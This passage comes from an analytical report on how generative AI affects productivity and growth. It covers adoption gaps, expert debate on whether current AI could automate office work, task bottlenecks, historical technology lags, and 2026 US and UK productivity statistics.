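If the other workers adopted AI as widely and used it as deeply as the high-skill group, their contribution would rise from 0.09 to 0.38 per cent and the total to 1.03 per cent. If they matched only that group's rate of adoption, the total would be 0.84 per cent, so a free subscription that closed the adoption gap without deepening use would achieve about a third of the improvement.

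Even if both groups used AI equally, the gap between them wouldn't narrow. The high-skill workers' output would rise by 1.08 per cent and the others' by 0.95 per cent, because AI can help with only a fifth of what the others do. An experiment that gave both groups the same suitable task would find strong skill compression that wouldn't occur in the economy as a whole.

Once the others are level with the high-skill group, doubling depth for both groups would raise the total from 1.03 to 2.05 per cent. Doubling depth for the high-skill group alone, with the others left where they started, would give 1.38 per cent. That is more than the 1.03 per cent from bringing the others level, which is awkward for anyone who wants both growth and equality.

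The formula treats the inputs as independent, but they aren't. People tend to use AI first where it helps most, so doubling depth would probably less than double the gain. Pass-through is the least certain input. The Danish study found that very little of the time saved became higher pay, but no study in this field has measured well how much of it becomes output.

### Would today's AI be enough?

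In the example, the gain nearly triples without any improvement in the AI, which is the case a fixed-capability model describes. People who follow AI closely disagree about how much the gain could grow if AI progress stopped.

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview that he expected AI to automate white-collar work within five years, even if progress in AI stalled (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He reasoned that the work is very valuable and that data on how people do it is easy to collect. The argument is strongest for repetitive office work. An insurer that spends a few million on a claims-settling system would recover the money quickly if the system replaced hundreds of workers.

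Bricken's argument assumes that AI methods stay fixed, but it allows for new models. For instance, a company could collect thousands of examples of clerks' work and train a more capable model on them. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still doubt that today's chatbots would transform the economy.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, disagreed with him. He wrote in June 2025 that if progress stopped then, less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get AI models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these tasks. He thinks this is because the models don't learn on the job. A human editor notices small mistakes, finds out what the audience likes and is much better after six months. A model can pick up Patel's preferences during a long session but loses them when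 it ends. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil only written notes to play from.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that some extra training would probably fix Patel's podcasting problems, but that no company had yet made this an easy-to-use feature. He also thought that something other than the inability to learn on the job held AI back in many useful tasks, including programming. But he agreed with Patel that mass automation of white-collar work was unlikely without further progress. *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* argues that once somebody works out how to make AI do a task, AI can keep doing it. The firm can learn in the model's place by improving its instructions, documents and checks. This works well for a standard claims letter but less well for an editor's judgement, which is hard to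 write down.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy more slowly than predicted. Someone has to turn a capable model into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their procedures and rules. Each step takes years, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that user counts are misleading because most users use AI very little, even if chatbots reached a billion people faster than any earlier technology.

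Slow diffusion only delays the gain, while Patel's argument also limits its size, though the limit is still high. Cognitive work earns about 60 per cent of American pay, by an estimate that Cunningham quotes, so a quarter of it would be about 15 per cent of the wage bill, more than ten times the labour saving in Acemoglu's forecast. Patel is sceptical only compared with people who expect AI to replace nearly all office work.

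The best direct evidence on gains from an unchanged tool comes from the support agents. Their productivity gain grew from 14 per cent in the first month to about 25 per cent after three months as they learned to use the assistant, then levelled off. That was one narrow job, and firms that redesigned their work around a tool might keep improving for longer.

Patel's trials used models from mid-2025, when Claude 4 Opus was new. A model from December 2026 could do much longer tasks alone, particularly in programming, so the case for a large effect from current AI is stronger than it was when the two sides argued. The objection about learning on the job remains. A Dwarkesh Podcast follow-up put human-level learning of this kind another five to ten years away.

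### Bottlenecks between tasks

Suppose an insurance clerk needs 15 minutes to judge a claim and 15 minutes to write the letter, so she settles 16 claims in an eight-hour day. If AI halves the writing time, she can settle 21. If AI writes the letters instantly, she can settle 32. Faster letter-writing can't more than double her output, because judging 32 claims takes the whole day.

Economists describe such limits with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest, while if it is above 1, people can shift towards the tasks that AI does best. Appel and colleagues' estimate of 1.8 points a year assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, and with 1.5 it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. Korinek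 and colleagues use 0.5, but they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so it isn't clear whether bottlenecks slow the gain or specialisation speeds it up.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses software to argue that bottlenecks will dominate. Spending on software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so even free software would add only a limited amount to output. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from making a share *s* of the economy's work free is

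1 / (1 − s)² − 1

For software, the gain is about 4 per cent, but it rises steeply with the share of work AI does. If AI did 30 per cent of all work at no cost, output would double, even with the bottlenecks. A skeptic who looks at programming and an enthusiast who expects AI to do most office work can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same formula. The formula leaves out the cost of the computers, which would be large.

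Researchers also disagree about whether bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, argues that bottlenecks, or "weak links", prevent much of the acceleration one might expect from automating both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes his argument and a rival model in which growth can still explode if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

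A bottleneck can benefit workers. Appel and colleagues cite Gans and Goldfarb (2026), who argue that automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay because the remaining tasks become more valuable. The gain lasts only until AI can do the whole job.

### Why electricity and computers paid off late

American factories bought electric motors decades before their productivity rose much. At first, engineers replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else as it was. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory floor to suit the work. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David concluded that such technologies need decades of complementary investment, as *The Innovation Tax* (2026) recounts.

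Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom began about a decade later. *The Innovation Tax* also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in which firms that bought information technology and let lower-level staff make more decisions had productivity gains three to five times as large as those of firms that only bought the technology. Firms that decentralised may have been better managed to begin with, so decentralising probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

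Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall at first. Suppose an insurer has 200 clerks who each settle 15 claims a day, and it takes 10 of them off claims for a year to redesign the process. Output per clerk falls by 5 per cent. The next year, all 200 settle claims again, at 16.5 a day each, which is 10 per cent more than at the start. Accountants record the redesign as a loss of output, although it was an investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the "productivity J-curve", and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gives it as a reason not to infer productivity from adoption figures.

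It is uncertain how long AI will take to produce a productivity boom. Goldman Sachs found that past booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. AI may be close to that level of adoption or far from it. Nearly half of American employees say their organisation has adopted AI, but only 18 per cent of businesses said so in late 2025. Most offices need no new wiring or machinery to use AI, which should shorten the wait, but changing who may approve a claim and who is responsible for a mistake takes as long as it did before.

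Acemoglu's example in his July essay is speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for the next twenty years. He attributes this to a company takeover, products aimed at the wrong market and poor compatibility. The example supports his case less well than it seems, because people may have ignored the program when they found it tiresome to correct. At 95 per cent accuracy, a 300-word letter contains about 15 wrong words. If the technology was the problem, better models would speed up the spread of AI more than he expects.

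Delays in AI's economic effects make the next few years hard to interpret. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the small effects in economic data so far fit both the modest scenario and the extreme one. Penn Wharton's small forecast is delayed too, with AI's contribution to growth peaking in 2032.

### Where the rule fails

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, but its error for total factor productivity is modest even when the changes are large. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the theorem gives a gain of 14.4 per cent and the full model gives 13.4 per cent. Ten-fold disagreements between economists therefore come from their inputs. The error grows when AI speeds up some parts of a job enormously and does not speed up others, which is why bottlenecks within jobs halve Appel and colleagues' estimate.

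A bigger gap is that the rule gives no value to products and occupations that don't yet exist, because it only adds up savings on work people already do. Penn Wharton's forecast leaves out new products and better quality for this reason. New products and occupations can matter a great deal over long periods. Sixty per cent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy institute in Washington. A forecast made in 1990 of what computers would save on typing and filing would have missed online shopping. But Acemoglu warns that some of the new tasks AI makes possible, such as online manipulation, could raise GDP while leaving people worse off.

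The rule also describes a single rise in the level of productivity. If AI speeds up research, it could raise the growth rate for years. A 2023 forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combined ordinary growth of 33 per cent over 20 years, an 18 per cent rise in the level of productivity, and an extra percentage point of growth a year from faster innovation. Together, these nearly doubled output, which would have risen by about 57 per cent without the extra point. Korinek and colleagues' newer model gives a much smaller effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical work such as building equipment and running experiments, and because new ideas raise productivity slowly. They call this a lower bound because the model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own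 development. They stop at 2030 largely because the model also excludes rapid advances in robotics, which could remove the physical bottleneck.

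## National productivity statistics

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ more than tenfold and can be checked against official statistics. American output per hour has grown faster since the pandemic than in the 2010s, but it is much harder to tell how much of the increase comes from AI.

### The latest American figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates output per hour each quarter for the nonfarm business sector, which covers most private firms outside farming. In November, its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annualised 3.6 per cent, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. On 8 December, the bureau revised these figures to 4.9 and 2.4 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

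The revision came almost entirely from better data on output. Mutikani (2026) reports in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the same data raised the estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. Annualising makes a small correction look large, because it multiplies any error by about four. The estimated rise in productivity during the quarter went from about 0.9 to 1.2 per cent. Even that difference of 0.3 percentage points is nearly half the gain in total factor productivity that Acemoglu forecast for a decade, so a single quarter can't confirm or refute a forecast like his.

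Productivity growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. It was 2.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and it must have averaged only about 1.3 per cent over the previous two quarters, given that growth for the year was 2.4 per cent.

American output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. But the earlier period was unusually weak, and the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent. Productivity growth has therefore returned to about its long-run average, which is good news but not a sign of a productivity revolution.

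Workers have received little of the latest gain. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation, while profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7 per cent. The *labour share*, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share has been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, so the record low is weak evidence that the owners of capital are taking much of the gain from AI, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

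### British figures and the problem of counting hours

Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), reports similar growth over the past year, although its figures cover the whole economy and not just private firms.

| Third quarter of 2026 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, compared with a year earlier | +2.4% | +2.5% |
| Output | +2.6% | +2.0% |
| Hours worked | +0.2% | −0.5% |
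| Average growth in output per hour since 2019 | 2.3% a year | About 1.2% a year |

British output per hour was 8.8 per cent above its 2019 average, according to the method that the ONS adopted as its main measure in November. The old method, which relied on people's answers to the Labour Force Survey, gives only 3.4 per cent. The two methods differ only in how they estimate hours. The new one starts from usual hours and adjusts for holidays, sickness and overtime. Over seven years, the gap between them is about 0.7 percentage points a year, as large as many forecasts of AI's effect.

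The new method is probably better, but the ONS still labels the results "official statistics in development". The ONS will have to keep estimating hours because the tax authority has dropped a plan to make employers report them, according to The Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator*.

*Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) lists administrative and support services, information and communication, and professional services as the strongest contributors to Britain's GDP growth in the third quarter. It mentions the Financial Times's suggestion that AI adoption may be part of the reason. That is possible, but an industry's output can grow without its productivity growing, and three months is too short a period to support the claim.

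### What else could raise productivity

American productivity growth picked up too early for AI to have started it. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a policy institute, dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's launch. Investment in AI was then small, while Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly think that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Neither argument rules out a contribution from AI since 2024, when many more people were using it.

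The business cycle is another possible explanation for the recent growth in productivity. Suppose an insurer needs 200 clerks but kept 220 through the pandemic because it expected business to recover. When it lets the extra 20 go, output per clerk rises by 10 per cent without any new technology. Philip Luck argues in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that this happened across the economy. He finds that output has grown about as fast as in 2013–19, while labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 to 5 per cent a year.

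Luck's best evidence is that the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 had the sharpest slowdown in hours worked afterwards. He also tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, and none predicted which industries cut back on labour or became more productive.

This is a good explanation for 2022 to 2024, the latest year with detailed industry data, but it gets weaker as time passes. An employer can shed its surplus workers only once, so growth from this source should fade, yet the faster growth has now lasted about four years. Hours are still flat, though, which could have several causes. Mutikani suggests that the productivity surge could explain weak job growth, but firms could equally be hiring fewer people for other reasons, which would raise output per hour.

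Investment can also raise output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) compares labour productivity with total factor productivity, which leaves out gains from extra equipment. Labour productivity has grown much faster since 2022. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, labour productivity rose by about 2.5 per cent, while total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, rose by 0.07 per cent. Almost all of that year's labour productivity growth therefore came from more capital per hour, more intensive work or a better-qualified workforce.

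Luck points out that total capital has also been growing more slowly than before the pandemic, which seems inconsistent with an investment boom. But capital per hour would still have grown faster if hours slowed more than capital did.

The San Francisco Fed also used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy had entered a long period of high growth. The estimate for late 2025 was 57 per cent based on labour productivity and 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. When the researchers ran the model on data up to 1997 only, the results were similarly mixed, although the computer boom was already under way. This is a reason not to dismiss AI just because total factor productivity is weak. But it is only one precedent, and a brief upturn could have looked the same.

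Building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them, but by less than the amount spent on them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the stock-market boom brings the total to 0.6 per cent. The effect on output per hour is probably smaller, since the extra demand also created jobs and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable.

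National productivity can also rise when workers move to more productive industries. Suppose 100 insurance workers each produce $80 an hour and 100 restaurant workers each produce $20, for an average of $50. If ten of the restaurant workers move to insurance and produce as much as their new colleagues, the average rises to $53, although neither industry has become more productive. Such moves are probably not the main cause of the recent pickup, because growth within industries has also risen.

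### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared the share of firms using AI in each industry with that industry's growth in output per hour from late 2023 to mid-2025. Output per hour grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher.

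AI use accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in growth between industries, but this doesn't show which came first. Fast-growing industries may have more money to spend on AI, and some of the heaviest users, such as software publishing, were growing quickly before ChatGPT existed.

Çakır Melek and Miller also measured how much each industry's contribution to national growth had risen since the 2010s, which takes account of both the industry's earlier growth and its size. AI use explained only 3 per cent of the variation between industries. Manufacturing's contribution, for instance, rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use AI less. This comparison is more relevant to the national pickup, and it suggests that AI explains little of it.

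Growth has also become more concentrated. National productivity grew about 2.5 per cent a year from mid-2022 to mid-2025, double the rate in the 2010s. But the industries that contributed least, which together make up about 64 per cent of the economy, added no net growth. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate.

Syverson compared 2019–25 with 2007–19 and found that productivity growth tended to speed up more in sectors that used more AI, though the pattern could be due to chance. Retail sped up a lot despite using little AI. Excluding it makes the correlation more than twice as strong, but Syverson admits that dropping a sector for this reason is treading on "thin statistical ice".

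The largest estimate comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's GDP figures. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022 with the rest. After 2021, total factor productivity grew about 2 points a year faster in the heavy users, after allowing for earlier differences. Choosing the heavy users by their AI use in 2018 instead reduced the estimate to 0.9 points, which could have been chance. Finance replaced education in the 2018 group, so the result depended on one sector out of five.

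The 2-point estimate is also implausibly large to be an effect of AI. It covers only 2022 and 2023, when about one in twenty American companies used AI. If firms with AI produced a tenth of the output in the sectors that use AI heavily, they would have needed an extra 20 points of growth a year to account for the estimate. Highfill and Samuels probably measured the effect of something else about these sectors, such as their recovery from the pandemic.

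Estimates based on workers' own reports give AI a larger role than most industry comparisons do. Bick and colleagues calculated that generative AI could have raised American productivity by 1.1 per cent between 2022 and late 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. That would be about half a point a year, which is most of the pickup that Syverson describes. But this is a potential gain based on the time people said they saved, and the Danish records and the surveys of executives give little sign that workers turned so much of that time into output. When company bosses linked AI to productivity on earnings calls, about 95 per cent of their sentences referred to the future, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

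### Unusual growth in the information sector

The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications, broadcasting and data centres, has had the most striking recent growth. The St. Louis Fed's note *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (October 2026) compares the sector with the whole economy.

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
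|---|---|---|
| Average per year, 2010 to 2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |

The sector grew 6 percentage points faster than usual, and the economy grew 1 point faster. Both grew at about 1.8 times their usual rates, so the sector's lead over the rest of the economy was, in proportion, no larger than its long-run lead.

Even so, the sector's 6 extra points of growth could matter nationally. It employs only 1.8 per cent of workers but produces more per head than most sectors. If it accounts for about a twentieth of GDP, the extra growth would add roughly 0.3 points to national growth, about a third of the economy's speed-up that year.

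It is unclear how much of this comes from *using* AI. Data centres need few staff and a lot of expensive equipment, so output per worker in the sector rises as companies build more of them, even if no programmer or journalist works any faster. The sector also includes companies that sell AI services. Highfill and Samuels had the same difficulty and did not try to separate producers of AI from its users. The St. Louis Fed's note is good evidence of an unusual change in the sector, but only weak evidence that AI is making its workers more productive.

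### Early diffusion or a lasting divide?

Concentrated growth is consistent with both outcomes that Imas describes. Under "lock-in", software and professional services pull ahead permanently, while under "catch-up" they gain first and other industries follow. Çakır Melek and Miller lean towards early diffusion as the explanation and note that the gains from computers also began in a few industries.

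The current pattern of productivity growth across industries does not clearly show who gains from AI. Retail and real estate are among the largest contributors to growth, and retail employs many low-paid workers and uses little AI. Industry averages also don't measure differences between colleagues, so a software firm's productivity could rise because its junior engineers caught up or because its best engineers improved the most.

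Researchers could separate the two outcomes by following the same industries and workers for several more years.

| What to measure | Expected under catch-up | Expected under lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in industries that adopt AI late | Speeds up after they adopt it | Barely changes after they adopt it |
| Depth of use among lower-paid workers | Approaches that of higher-paid workers in similar tasks | Stays far behind |
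| Output and pay of colleagues who started at different levels | Gaps narrow | Gaps widen |

Industries differ in how much of their work suits AI, so the useful test is whether late adopters gain as much per hour of suitable work as early adopters did.

Economists can look for signs that AI is behind the growth by watching whether total factor productivity starts to catch up with labour productivity, and whether growth stays high once hours start rising again. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes monitoring indicators to see whether AI continues to affect mainly investment or starts to affect jobs and national productivity.

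However, several more years of weak total factor productivity growth would not settle the matter, because of the productivity J-curve. Syverson and his co-authors found that official figures could understate the gains from earlier technologies for more than a decade. This makes the "early diffusion" view hard to disprove, since both slow growth now and fast growth later would fit it. Data on individual firms would be a stricter test. For instance, adding recent company accounts to the Danish payroll study would show whether the firms that use AI most also produce more.
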